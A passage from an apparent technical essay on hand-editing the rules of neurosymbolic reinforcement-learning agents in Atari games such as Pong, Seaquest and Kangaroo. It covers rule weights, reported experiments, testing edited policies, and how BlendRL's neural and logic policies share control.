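A new rule needs a head that belongs to one of the game's actions, a body made of predicates that have valuation functions, and a weight. Adding it to an existing weight vector lowers the weights of the rules already there. If a new rule gets 0.3 in the vector that contains the GetOut jump rule, the jump rule falls from 0.574 to 0.402, even if the new rule is unrelated to jumping. A separate vector for the new rule is cleaner because it leaves the other weights unchanged. The softmax then gives the rule a weight of 1. For a lower weight, a dummy rule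 whose body is never true can hold the remainder in the same vector.

A new rule can have no effect if an existing rule outweighs it. In the example Seaquest rules that Shindo and colleagues print, the submarine goes up if the oxygen is empty (0.73) or if a diver is above it (0.42), and left if a diver is to its left (0.31). Suppose someone adds a sensible rule, with a weight of 0.3, to dive when a shark is close by and higher up. If there is also a diver above, going up scores 0.42 and diving at most 0.3, so the submarine rises towards the shark.

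Training could raise the weight later, but a low weight rises slowly because, as shown earlier, the gradient on a rule's raw weight is proportional to the rule's current weight. A rule that starts at 0.01 gets about a thirtieth of the gradient it would get at 0.3, so a new rule needs a substantial starting weight to be tested fairly in training.

Adding more rules for the action is not a reliable remedy either. If two rules for diving are in separate weight vectors, together they score about as much as the stronger one, because the soft-or takes roughly the maximum. If they have the same action predicate and are in one vector, their scores add up, but they share that vector's total weight of 1.

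### Giving one rule priority

In an if-else program, a person can make one rule override all the others by putting it first. Kohler and colleagues did this in Seaquest with the line `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"` at the top of their program. When that condition holds, the program returns `UP` and skips every test below it, including those about sharks. Order also matters in the SCoBots policy in their survey, where the first true rule determines the action and `NOOP` is the default. In a logic policy, the sums and soft-ors give the same result whatever order the rules are in, so putting a rule first doesn't make it override the others.

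A higher weight comes closest. In the Seaquest example, a weight of 0.6 would place the shark rule between the diver rule at 0.42 and the oxygen rule at 0.73. But this ranking is strict only when all the rule bodies have the same valuation. With a shark clearly overhead, the submarine would dive until `is_empty` rose above 0.6/0.73, or about 0.82. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much oxygen remains at that valuation.

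A new rule with weight $w$ is certain to win once the truth value of its body exceeds $w_{max}/w$, where $w_{max}$ is the highest score that any other action can reach. In GetOut, $w_{max}$ is 0.574 if only the printed rules count, so even a new rule with a weight of 1 is certain to win only when its conditions are more than 57 per cent true. In Loot, they would have to be more than 99.5 per cent true. A person could bypass the softmax and set the weight to 10, which would give the rule priority in both games. However, the rule would then also win in GetOut when its conditions were only 6 per cent true, causing many false alarms.

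A negated condition avoids this by keeping the weaker rule from applying. The printed policies that NUDGE learned contain no negation sign, but the one for GetOut uses a separate predicate, `not_have_key`, that does the same job. A person could likewise define `not_closeby` as 1 minus `closeby`, and use it to make the agent jump earlier on its way to a door on the right. This takes two more atoms in the body of `right_go_to_door`, where O1 is the agent:

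```
type(O3,enemy), not_closeby(O1,O3)
```

Walking now scores 0.562 × (1 − `closeby`), while jumping still scores 0.574 × `closeby`. Jumping scores higher once `closeby` exceeds 0.49, down from 0.98. Reducing the walking rule's weight to 0.287 would lower the threshold almost as much. However, the reduced weight would apply in every frame, so an agent that samples its actions would walk less reliably even with no enemy nearby.

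The new condition works in GetOut but fails in GetOut+, which has five enemies. The rule now requires only that *some* enemy is not close. If one enemy is next to the agent and the other four are far away, the soft-or picks a distant one and the agent keeps walking. In a level with no enemies, `O3` has nothing to match, so the agent would never walk right to the door. The person needs a predicate that takes every enemy into account and is true when there are none. The Kangaroo agent has one, `nothing_around(Player)`. It takes only the player as an argument, so its valuation function has to check the surrounding objects.

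### Rules without weights

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) rely entirely on conditions to settle conflicts. Their policy is a neural network with two layers, one that acts as a set of "and" statements and one that acts as "or". After training, they round every weight to 6, 0 or −6. In the "and" layer, 6 means an atom must be true, −6 means it must be false, and 0 means it does not matter. The network then translates directly into a logic program. A person can edit this program and convert it back into a network, which runs faster. This two-way conversion works for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

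An added condition does not weaken a rule in this system. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each "and" node has a built-in offset:

$$\beta = \max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|$$

When all $n$ conditions of a rule hold, its inputs add up to $6n$ and its offset is $6 - 6n$, so the total is always 6. If one condition fails, the total drops to −6 and the rule is false. The number of conditions doesn't affect these totals, whereas in NUDGE each uncertain condition lowers the score.

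Baugh and colleagues require exactly one action to be true in each state, and a term in the training loss pushes the network towards this. An edit made after training can violate that requirement. If someone adds a rule for moving up that applies in the same state as a rule for moving left, the program outputs both actions, and without graded weights it has no way to choose between them. The person then has to add a "not" condition to one of the rules and check that this doesn't leave some other state without any action.

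For policies that choose actions at random, Baugh and colleagues extract a different kind of program, which lists a probability for each action under every combination of true and false "and" nodes that can occur. Nine nodes allow up to 512 combinations, so removing one unwanted behaviour could mean changing many lines. This makes the program much harder to edit by hand.

### States that no rule covers

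Deleting a rule can also leave an agent with no rule that applies to its situation. If someone deletes the GetOut rule for going left to the key, no printed rule applies when the key is on the left and the enemy is far away. All four actions then score about 0. An agent that samples its actions chooses almost at random and may still reach the key by luck. A greedy agent takes whichever action the program's tie-breaking selects, which could be the same one in every frame. The small bonus from the soft-or can also break the tie in favour of actions with more action predicates.

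A default rule avoids this. In Pong, a person could add a `NOOP` rule with a weight of 0.05 that requires only that the player exists. The paddle would then keep still whenever nothing else scored higher. The default also overrides rules whose conditions hardly hold. The projected-ball rule for `UP` would need a body value above 0.12 to beat it. In the frame with the enemy rule deleted, `NOOP` would win with 0.05 against 0.042, and deleting the keep-still rule as well would no longer send the paddle back up.

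Uncovered states are hard to find by reading the rules, but a person can look for them in recorded games. Baugh and colleagues use a similar check when they prune their networks. In deterministic tasks, they remove a connection only if the agent still takes the same path through the game. In other tasks, they remove it only if no action's probability changes by more than a set threshold in any state. An editor could run the old and new rules on the same recorded frames and list every frame where the move changes. For the Pong deletion, the list should contain mostly frames where the ball is moving away from the paddle or is level with it. Any other frames would be worth checking before the edited agent plays a full game.

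## What happened when people edited policies

Few researchers have rewritten a game-playing policy by hand and then measured how well it played. The clearest result for weighted logic rules comes from 3Fishes-C, where Delfosse and colleagues replaced NUDGE's "is bigger" atom with a "same colour" atom. Without further training, the edited agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for a neural agent and −0.64 for random play.

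### Swapping size for colour

The agent's fish is green, so "same colour" selects the green fish, which are the edible ones. Training had set the rule weights for the size atom, but they also worked for the colour atom, so the researchers could adapt the agent by changing one concept and keeping the rest of what it had learned.

The NUDGE paper also reports two variants in which nobody edited the agent. The table gives average returns with standard deviations.

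| Variant | Edit to NUDGE | NUDGE | Neural PPO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes-C | Size atom replaced by colour atom | 3.26 ± 0.20 | −0.37 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.17 |
| GetOut+ | None | 3.60 ± 2.93 | −20.88 ± 0.57 | −22.5 ± 0.41 |
| Loot-C | None | 5.63 ± 0.33 | 0.83 ± 0.49 | 0.56 ± 0.29 |

NUDGE beat the neural agent by a wide margin in GetOut+ and Loot-C without any edit, so its lead in 3Fishes-C does not show how much the edit helped. Measuring that would require a score for the unedited NUDGE agent in 3Fishes-C, which the paper does not give. The unedited agent would probably have played badly, because "is bigger" should be close to 0 in both directions when all fish are the same size. The only printed rule that could then apply is `left_to_eat`, which has no size test.

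The variant is also easier than the original game. NUDGE averaged only 0.05 in ordinary 3Fishes, and Delfosse and colleagues attribute its higher score in 3Fishes-C to small red fish being easier to dodge than big ones. The neural agent did worse than NUDGE in ordinary 3Fishes, so it probably scored below 0.05 there. It may have lost only a few tenths of a point in the variant, in which case most of the gap between the two agents comes from NUDGE's gain.

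The neural agent got no adaptation. A neural network has no atoms to exchange, but a person could have changed its input instead. If that input included the size of each fish, a few lines of code could have reported every green fish as small and every red fish as big. The input would then have been close to what the network had trained on. This comparison would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap considerably.

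The researchers also had advantages that a person correcting a faulty agent would often lack. They had built the system and designed the variant, so they already knew that colour had taken over the role of size, and a predicate for colour was available. The result therefore shows that an edit can be quick when nobody has to work out what is wrong.

GetOut+, which has five enemies instead of one, would have been a harder test of editing. NUDGE's score fell from 17.86 with one enemy to 3.60 with five, but the researchers did not edit the rules. They could have watched the lost games, looked for the rule responsible and tried to repair it.

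### Editing Python programs

Kohler and colleagues edited the Python programs that their INTERPRETER method extracts from neural agents. In Seaquest, they added a line at the top of the program to send the submarine up when it has a diver. This raised the share of cases with at least one diver saved from 18.6 per cent to 98.5 per cent, without retraining.

The original program has no branch for fetching divers, so the submarine must have been picking them up by accident while it hunted sharks. It lacked only a rule for taking them to the surface, which made the fault unusually easy to correct with one line. An agent that never touched a diver would also have needed rules for finding and reaching one.

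The percentage leaves out most of what happens in a game. Kohler and colleagues give no total score for the edited program in their text, and the score may well have fallen, because the new line returns a plain `UP` and overrides the tests for sharks, so the submarine neither shoots nor dodges on its way to the surface. A fuller report would include the total score, the length of each game and the number of submarines lost.

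"At least one diver" is also a weak measure, because an agent that saved one diver would get the same result as an agent that saved ten. The edited submarine heads for the surface as soon as it has one diver, although the goal is to rescue as many as possible.

Kohler and colleagues report that replacing the enemy's height with the ball's in the Pong program avoided the drop in LazyEnemy, and that the edited program played the ordinary game as well as the original, which scores 15.5 there. They show the comparison only as a chart.

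The edited test matters only while the ball is on the enemy's half of the screen. In LazyEnemy, the enemy has already stopped moving when the ball starts back towards the agent. Until the ball crosses the middle, the unedited program therefore reads the enemy's height, which no longer matches the ball's.

The test compares the enemy's height with a fixed threshold, 0.25. Kohler and colleagues repaired it by changing the variable and keeping the threshold. This simple change worked because the program uses normalised positions, and the enemy's height is almost identical in ordinary play to the height that replaced it. That similarity is also why the shortcut arose. If the misleading cue had been on a different scale, such as the enemy's speed, they would have had to find a new threshold as well.

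Their third edit, in Tennis, added structure to a policy instead of correcting a misunderstanding. No program of up to 64 nodes could match the neural agent there. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the game has two situations, depending on which side of the net the player is on. They extracted a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote one test to choose between them. The combination beat a single 64-node program of about the same total size. Part of that gain came from new learning, because they had to extract both programs again, but a person supplied the idea of splitting the task.

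### Removing a concept and training again

In their SCoBots work, Delfosse and colleagues corrected the Pong agent by removing the enemy from its list of objects and training a new agent. This did not lower the average score, which was 17.5 for the new agent and 17.2 for the old one. The new agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the enemy to reach.

The corrected agent could also play the NoEnemy variant, but this adds little evidence because the agent never receives the enemy's position, so hiding the enemy doesn't change its input. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without the misleading cue. However, the researchers also removed several other relations and two redundant actions, so the small difference between 17.5 and 17.2 doesn't isolate the effect of removing the enemy.

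Training the new agent took 20 million frames, or 5 hours and 42 minutes, while Kohler and colleagues changed one variable and needed no training. However, removing the enemy from the input rules out every strategy that uses its position, including ones nobody has noticed, whereas changing one test leaves any other such strategies in place.

Removing a concept cannot fix an agent whose reward favours the wrong behaviour, so for Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. The agent earns this reward by moving up, and by moving left on some floors and right on the others. The agent trained with it completed the level every time and averaged 4050 points, compared with 2777 for the unguided agent.

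A new reward can introduce a new fault. In Skiing, the player goes down a slope and must pass between pairs of flags. The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them and stay there. They found this fault because a skier standing still is easy to notice, but they could have missed a less obvious one. They then added a reward for speed. The final agent scored −6,530, where scores closer to zero are better, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human.

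### What further training does to an edit

Training a logic policy further after editing it, for example to let the other rules adjust, can undo the edit. NUDGE's weight update includes the reward, through the critic's error δ, but has no term for what the editor intended.

Take a rule for action $a$ whose body has the valuation $c$ in state $s$ and whose weight is $w^*$. Suppose no other rule in its weight vector applies in that state and this vector determines the action's score. Averaging the update over all the actions the agent might take gives an expected change in the rule's raw weight of

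$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, w^*(1-w^*)\, c$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, the return after action $a$ minus the policy's average return in state $s$. None of the other factors can be negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the weight rises or falls. If the action still leads to a higher return than the alternatives in the states where the rule applies, training raises the weight again.

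Suppose a Kangaroo policy has a rule for punching monkeys with a weight of 0.6, and someone lowers it to 0.05. Punching still earns more points than climbing, so the advantage stays positive and training pushes the weight back up. This push is initially about a fifth as strong as before the edit, because the factor $w^*(1-w^*)$ has fallen from 0.24 to about 0.05. It grows as the weight recovers.

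How long the relapse takes depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. NUDGE uses Adam, which largely evens out the size of the steps, with a learning rate of 0.001. If every step pushes in the same direction, each raw weight moves by about 0.001 per step. In a vector with two candidates, the two raw weights move in opposite directions, and their difference has to change by

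$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 3.35$$

The rule would take about 1,700 optimiser steps to regain its old weight. NUDGE updates its policy every 1,000 game steps, so with ten optimiser steps per update, this would take roughly 170,000 game steps. A person who trained the edited policy for only 20,000 game steps might wrongly conclude that the edit was stable.

Deleting the rule prevents this particular relapse, because the formula gives a change of 0 when a rule's weight is exactly 0, however large the advantage. But the incentive remains, and training can raise the weight of another rule that leads to the same behaviour. For example, if someone deleted "go up if the enemy is higher than the player" from the nine-rule Pong policy, two of the remaining rules would still refer to the enemy.

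Freezing a rule's raw weight doesn't fix its final weight, because the softmax also depends on the raw weights of the other candidates. If the rule's final weight is 0.05 and training lowers all the other raw weights by 1, its final weight rises to 0.125. To hold it at 0.05, a person has to freeze the whole vector or move the rule to a separate frozen vector.

The remaining option is to change what the agent is rewarded for, by changing either the reward or the game. In ordinary Pong, following the enemy earns nearly the same return as following the ball, so training does little to strengthen the ball rules over the enemy rules. In the LazyEnemy variant, following the ball earns more, so training there should strengthen the ball rules.

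Replacing an atom in a rule is safer than lowering a rule's weight, because NUDGE's training changes only the weights once it has its candidate rules. If training resumed, the colour atom in 3Fishes-C would stay in place. An INTERPRETER program has no weights to train, but extracting it again would probably bring back the enemy's height, because the neural agent it imitates still has the shortcut. Neither group resumed training after its edits, so the relapse described here is inferred from the update formula and still needs to be tested.

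### Keeping the rules outside the policy

A person can also avoid the problem by keeping the correction outside the part of the agent that learns. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose that an agent consult a separate, readable specification whenever it acts. The specification is a knowledge graph, a network of facts and rules. Its applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, its hard constraints forbid actions, and its soft preferences penalize actions without forbidding them.

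A filter called a shield enforces the hard constraints. It removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose a Kangaroo agent punches with probability 0.90, climbs with probability 0.02 and makes other moves with probability 0.08. Forbidding punches raises the probability of climbing to 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and that of the other moves to 0.8. The ban takes effect immediately and further training cannot remove it, but the agent is no better at climbing than before. If the constraints forbid every action in some state, nothing is left to rescale, so the designer needs a fallback.

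Preferences are harder to change immediately. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest subtracting a preference's penalty from the reward, but this has no effect until training resumes, because a trained policy does not use the reward to choose moves. They also suggest reweighting the allowed actions directly, which would work at once. They accept that some edits will need limited further training before the agent plays well again.

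This position paper from an AAAI symposium contains no experiment, and nobody has tested its proposal. Khandelwal and colleagues propose three measurements for future experiments: how often the agent succeeds right after an edit, how often it breaks a constraint, and how quickly it recovers with a fixed amount of further training. The 3Fishes-C experiment covers only the first. Khandelwal and colleagues also warn that a correct edit can fail if its symbols do not match what the agent observes.

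### How to test an edit

The experiments suggest a procedure that people could follow with any editable policy. The procedure requires a copy of the old policy because most of the measurements compare the old and edited versions.

Both versions of the policy should play the original game with the same settings, and the tester should record whether each one achieves the intended goal as well as its score. Atari games need many repetitions. In the setup used for the SCoBots agents, the game repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent, so even a deterministic policy gets different results. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, playing 30 games per version gives a standard error of about 1 point for the difference between the averages, so a loss of less than 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

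The old and edited versions should also both play the variant that exposed the fault. Without the old version's score, nobody can tell how much the edit contributed, as in 3Fishes-C. If the test also includes a neural agent, that agent should get a comparable adaptation, such as a changed input or the same amount of human effort.

An edited policy should ideally be tested on a new variant that played no part in the edit, because someone who edits with one variant in mind can easily produce a rule that works only there. Ideally, another person chooses the new variant after the edit is final. For 3Fishes-C, the new variant could make the agent's own fish red while the green fish remain edible. An agent with the "same colour" atom would then swim towards the dangerous fish, because its rule checks for a matching colour rather than for green. For Pong, the enemy could move at random, which would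 also reveal whether the policy relies on the enemy's position while the ball is moving away.

A log of changed decisions should record the move each version of the agent would choose in every frame of both the old agent's games and the edited agent's. The old agent's games alone are not enough, because the edited agent gets into situations the old one never reached, such as rising through a group of sharks with a diver on board. With this log, the tester can separate the changes the edit was meant to cause from the rest. In Seaquest, the frames to check first are those in which the old program would have dodged or shot a shark and the new one goes up.

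If training continues after the edit, the tester should repeat all four tests and record the rule weights at regular intervals. In the Kangaroo example, a rise in the punching rule's weight from 0.05 to 0.1 may not have changed any moves yet, but it shows that the reward is still moving the policy back towards punching the monkeys.

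## Editing rules when a neural network shares control

In NUDGE, the rules choose every move. A BlendRL agent also has a neural policy that works from the pixels, so a rewritten rule changes only part of each decision. Shindo and colleagues added the neural policy because some skills, such as lining up a submarine with a shark before shooting, are hard to write as rules.

The agents were compared in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs ladders to reach a princess while a gorilla rolls barrels down. The scores below are human-normalised, so 0 is random play and 100 is the human reference.

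| Game | NUDGE | Neural PPO | DQN | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 112.1 | 26.1 | 98.4 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | −3.6 | 14.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 1.7 | 28.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

NUDGE did no better than random play in Seaquest, but its incomplete rules gave it little chance. It used the same rules as BlendRL, and the researchers had deliberately left three facts out of the instructions for writing them: the kangaroo can punch, the submarine can shoot and the player in Donkey Kong can jump over barrels. They wanted to see whether BlendRL's neural policy could make up for the missing concepts, and it did. The table therefore doesn't show how well NUDGE would have played with a complete set of rules, and one extra rule for shooting might have closed part of the gap.

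The size of BlendRL's lead is also uncertain. When *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* retrained BlendRL for comparison, BlendRL scored 1,482 points in Kangaroo, 117 in Seaquest and 85 in Donkey Kong, compared with the 12,619, 4,204 and 3,541 that Shindo and colleagues had reported. Neural PPO's Kangaroo score was instead higher in the later paper, at 14,592 points compared with 790 in Shindo and colleagues' paper. Both papers come from TU Darmstadt. Shindo and colleagues ran 512 games in parallel instead of 128, removed the falling coconuts from Kangaroo and started the agent at random positions, but neither paper explains the discrepancy in scores.

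### How the two policies combine

A BlendRL agent has three parts. The neural policy is a convolutional network that takes in the last four frames, the logic policy applies weighted rules to the list of objects, and a blending module decides how much each of them counts. The blending weight β is the neural policy's share of control in the current state $s$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\, \pi_{neural}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{logic}(a \mid s)$$

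The agent then samples its move from the combined probabilities. If β is 0.8 and the two policies give punching probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent punches with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

GPT-4o wrote the rules and predicates, but people supplied most of the strategy. The prompt for Kangaroo contains an English sentence for each of the three printed action rules, such as an instruction to go right when the player is to the left of a ladder on the same level. GPT-4o mainly translated these sentences into logic. Given five rules from a trained NUDGE agent as examples of the format, it produced the correct set in all ten attempts for each game. It did just as well with three deliberately bad rules, but never succeeded without examples. Someone who can't write logic clauses could probably edit a rule by changing its English sentence and generating the rules again.

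Training adjusts the rule weights, the neural policy and the weights in the blending module together, using PPO over 20 million game steps. One danger of training them together is that one policy takes over and the other falls out of use. To discourage this, Shindo and colleagues add an entropy term to the training objective:

$$R = -\beta \log \beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

$R$ is 0.69 when the policies share control equally and only 0.06 when β is 0.99. Its coefficient is 0.01, so it pushes β only weakly towards 0.5 and does not guarantee the rules a minimum share of control.

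### How far a rule edit can reach

Suppose someone rewrites the rules and leaves the neural policy and the blending module as they are. The neural term is the same before and after the edit, so it cancels out of the difference:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s) = (1-\beta)\big(\pi'_{logic}(a \mid s) - \pi_{logic}(a \mid s)\big)$$

The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1. This means no edit to the action rules can change any action's probability by more than 1 − β. The table applies this limit to a state where the neural policy punches with probability 0.9.

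| β | Largest possible change | Lowest chance of punching | Highest chance of punching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.8, the agent punches at least 72 per cent of the time even if every rule favours climbing. At β = 0.2, the rules can make punching rare but can't eliminate it.

If the agent takes the most probable action instead of sampling, an edit either changes the move or has no effect. Suppose the neural policy prefers punching to climbing by a margin $d$. The strongest possible edit makes the logic policy climb with certainty, which puts climbing ahead only if $\beta d < 1-\beta$. At β = 0.8, no edit can overturn a margin above 0.25, but when β is below 0.5, a strong enough edit can overturn any margin. Shindo and colleagues mention a rigid version of the blending module that gives full control to the neural policy when β is above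 0.5 and to the rules otherwise. Edits to the rules would then have their full effect in some states and none in the others, which would at least make them easier to test.

The limit applies to a single decision, and small changes can add up over a game. At β = 0.8, if the rules always choose an action and the neural policy never does, the agent has an 89 per cent chance of taking it at least once in ten frames. That's enough to fire a shot but not to climb a ladder, which takes many moves in the same direction.

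Most edits fall well short of the limit, because the logic policy rarely gives any action a high probability. The trained action rules for Seaquest have weights between 0.21 and 0.24. With a plain softmax over four directions, a fully satisfied rule at 0.24 gives its direction a probability of only 30 per cent, against 23 per cent for each of the others. Deleting the rule would lower that probability to 25 per cent, and at β = 0.8 the agent's overall probability of choosing that direction would fall by about one percentage point. The program may scale the scores up before the softmax, as the figures in the NUDGE paper also suggested, so it's worth printing the logic policy's probabilities for a few frames before editing.

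### Editing the blending rules

The blending module can itself be a set of weighted rules, which gives a person something else to edit. The trained Kangaroo agent has three, whose heads name a policy instead of an action:

| Weight | Head | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | `neural` | A monkey is close to the player (`closeby`) |
| 0.51 | `neural` | A coconut is close to the player (`closeby`) |
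| 0.11 | `logic` | The player has nothing nearby (`nothing_around`) |

The weights skew this division of control toward the neural policy. Suppose `nothing_around` is 1 minus the valuation of `closeby` for the nearest monkey. The neural policy then has more than half the control once 0.78 × `closeby` exceeds 0.11 × (1 − `closeby`), which happens at a `closeby` of about 0.12. Raising the weight of the last rule to 0.78 would move that point to 0.5, so the rules for climbing would keep most of the control until a monkey was much nearer.

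Shindo and colleagues don't say how they convert the scores for `neural` and `logic` into β. If the program divides each score by the sum of both, β is 1 next to a monkey and 0 when the kangaroo is alone. With a plain softmax, which *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* uses in a similar module, β would be 0.69 next to a monkey and 0.47 when the kangaroo is alone, so the neural policy would have nearly half the control even on an empty floor. Shindo and colleagues' plots show β close to 0 in some states and close to 1 in others, which fits division or a scaled softmax better.

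Deleting a blending rule may not do what the person expects. Without the monkey rule, neither remaining rule applies when a monkey is next to the kangaroo and no coconut is close, because `nothing_around` is false. Both scores are then 0, so a softmax splits control equally, and dividing each score by their sum is undefined. To give the logic policy control in these states, the person has to add a rule such as `logic(X) :- closeby(Player,Monkey)`.

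In Seaquest, the blending rules can matter more than the action rules. The trained agent has five of them.

| Weight | Favours | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Neural | An enemy is close |
| 0.74 | Neural | A missile is close |
| 1.00 | Logic | The submarine has a full load of divers |
| 0.02 | Logic | A diver is visible |
| 0.02 | Logic | Oxygen is low |

Suppose the submarine is running out of oxygen with a shark next to it. The neural side scores 0.98 and the logic side 0.02, so the neural policy's weight, β, is 0.98 by division or 0.72 by softmax. The action rule for surfacing applies, but editing it could change the chance of going up by at most 0.02 or 0.28, respectively. The purely neural PPO agents never learned to surface. If the neural policy here hasn't either, the submarine will probably keep fighting until its oxygen runs out. Someone who read only the action rules might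 spend a long time adjusting the one for surfacing. Raising the 0.02 in the blending rule to 0.98 would help more, because it would give the two policies equal control in this state.

*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* handles the same conflict by putting conditions on its blending rules. In Seaquest, the neural blending rule applies only when oxygen is high, no diver is visible and the submarine isn't full. When oxygen is low, the logic rules lead, no matter how many sharks are nearby. In Kangaroo, the neural rule applies only when plenty of time remains, and a separate rule gives control to the logic side when time is short. This limits how long the agent can stay behind to punch monkeys.

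### What it costs to give the rules more control

Giving the rules more control makes the agent easier to predict and correct, but it also exposes gaps in the rules. The NUDGE agents show roughly what would happen at β = 0, since they had the same action rules and no neural policy. They scored 76 per cent less than BlendRL in Kangaroo, 98 per cent less in Seaquest and 97 per cent less in Donkey Kong. The comparison isn't exact. NUDGE trained its rule weights for every situation, while BlendRL trained its rule weights alongside a neural policy that handled most of the fighting, so a BlendRL agent switched to β = 0 after training could do even worse than NUDGE.

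The logic policy plays well without enemies. Rößler (2025), in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at TU Darmstadt, removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and tested the logic policy alone. In Kangaroo, it reached the joey twice per episode on average, compared with 0.58 times for a purely neural agent. In Seaquest, where the goal was to rescue divers, it achieved 20.5 goals per episode, compared with 10.5 for the neural agent. So the rules for finding ladders and divers are sound, and the low scores in the full games come at least partly from the policy having no way to fight or dodge.

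This matters for the agent's safety. Turning β down near monkeys would stop a neural policy from punching them for points, but the kangaroo would then walk towards the ladder without defending itself. A better order is to write rules for dodging and punching first, test them with β fixed at 0, and only then shift control.

Shindo and colleagues also tried a neural network as the blending module. This module has no rules to read, so a person can record β in each frame but can't see why it is high or change it in only one kind of situation. Agents with the neural module also performed worse, with average returns over ten random seeds of 91.6 in Kangaroo and 17.8 in Seaquest, compared with 186 and 39.9 for agents with blending rules. The paper doesn't explain why these returns are on a different scale from its main results. The neural module also divided control less evenly, with β closer to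 0 or 1. When β is close to 1, the agent's action rules are still readable, but editing them has almost no effect.

Even readable blending rules depend on an accurate object list. When Shindo and colleagues hid objects from trained agents at random, part of the performance loss came from the blending module. If the list omits a monkey, `nothing_around` is true and the logic policy takes control when the agent needs to fight. The monkey may well be visible in the neural policy's pixel input, but with β near 0 that policy has little influence on the action.

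### Which policy is in charge during play

How much a rule edit affects the agent's behavior depends on β in the states the agent visits. Shindo and colleagues recorded a trained agent over 1,000 steps of Kangaroo and Seaquest, and each policy had more control at different times. In Seaquest, the balance also shifted during training. Early on, the agent met few enemies and relied mostly on the rules to collect divers. As it scored more points, the game sent more enemies, and the neural policy gained control. An edit that works well on a half-trained agent may therefore have much less effect once the agent has improved.

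One of their results contradicts the rest of the paper. From 10,000 steps of Seaquest, they conclude that the logic policy mostly carries out reactive actions such as firing, while the neural policy does the rest. But none of the six printed action rules makes the agent fire. The TU Darmstadt group's overview page, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, also describes the logic policy as unaware that it can shoot, which is why the neural policy takes over under threat. The labels for the two policies were probably swapped in the text or the plot. Until someone checks, an editor can't use the figure to determine which policy is responsible for which actions.

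The paper's robustness test removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. Neural PPO scored 0 in all three games, while BlendRL averaged 187 ± 120, 113 ± 106 and 263 ± 124, respectively. Shindo and colleagues take this as evidence that BlendRL copes with changes to the game. The result is encouraging for the rules, but without enemies, only the blending rules that favour the logic policy can apply. We therefore learn little from the test about the neural policy, which has more control when enemies are close.

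### Can a shortcut survive in the neural policy?

Editing the rules doesn't change the neural network's weights. For example, an imaginary BlendRL agent for Pong might have rules that follow the ball and a neural policy that has learned to follow the enemy's paddle. In one frame of LazyEnemy, the ball is above the agent's paddle and the enemy has stopped below it. The logic policy moves up with probability 0.9, while the neural policy moves down with probability 0.9. Each policy splits the remaining 0.1 equally between the other two actions.

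| β | Chance of moving up, towards the ball | Chance of moving down, towards the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The rules are correct in both rows, but at β = 0.8 the agent still misses most of the balls, and a person who had checked every rule would not know why.

The problem is worse in Kangaroo. The neural policy controls the agent near monkeys, and the game gives too many points for punching them. As long as monkeys keep coming, β stays high and the rules for climbing have little influence. A neural policy that keeps the kangaroo in the corner where the monkeys arrive therefore also keeps β high.

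Further training can increase its share. In a plain policy-gradient update, averaging over the actions the agent might take gives an expected push on β of

$$\sum_a A(s,a)\big(\pi_{neural}(a \mid s) - \pi_{logic}(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is again the advantage of action $a$ over the policy's average. The push is positive wherever the neural policy's choices earn more than the rules' choices. The entropy term pushes back, but only by $0.01 \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$, which is 0.046 at β = 0.99. If the neural policy earns more than that on average, the entropy term can't keep β below 0.99, provided the blending module can produce such a high value.

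If someone rewrites the rules to make the kangaroo climb and then resumes training on the ordinary score, the agent can go back to punching even if the action rules and their weights stay the same. Freezing the blending module would keep training from shifting control to the neural policy. The neural policy could still learn to punch more often, so the person would have to freeze it too or change the reward.

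Rößler also warns that a blending module might learn to ignore the logic policy completely to collect short-term rewards that only the neural policy can earn, though he didn't measure this effect. To avoid it, he first trained the logic policy alone with β fixed at 0, then froze it and trained the other two parts. He also gave the agent 20 points for reaching the goal and 1 for any other scoring event. But *GRAIL*, which builds on BlendRL, reports a trade-off between earning reward and completing the goal in the full games, so blending a neural policy with rules doesn't eliminate the conflict.

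No one seems to have published an experiment that corrects a BlendRL agent's rules and then checks its neural policy for the old shortcut. Shindo and colleagues' paper contains no rule edits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey, describes reasoning shortcuts as "relatively underexplored" in neurosymbolic reinforcement learning. The survey uses the term more narrowly, for systems that satisfy the given logic while attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts, but the two research gaps are related.

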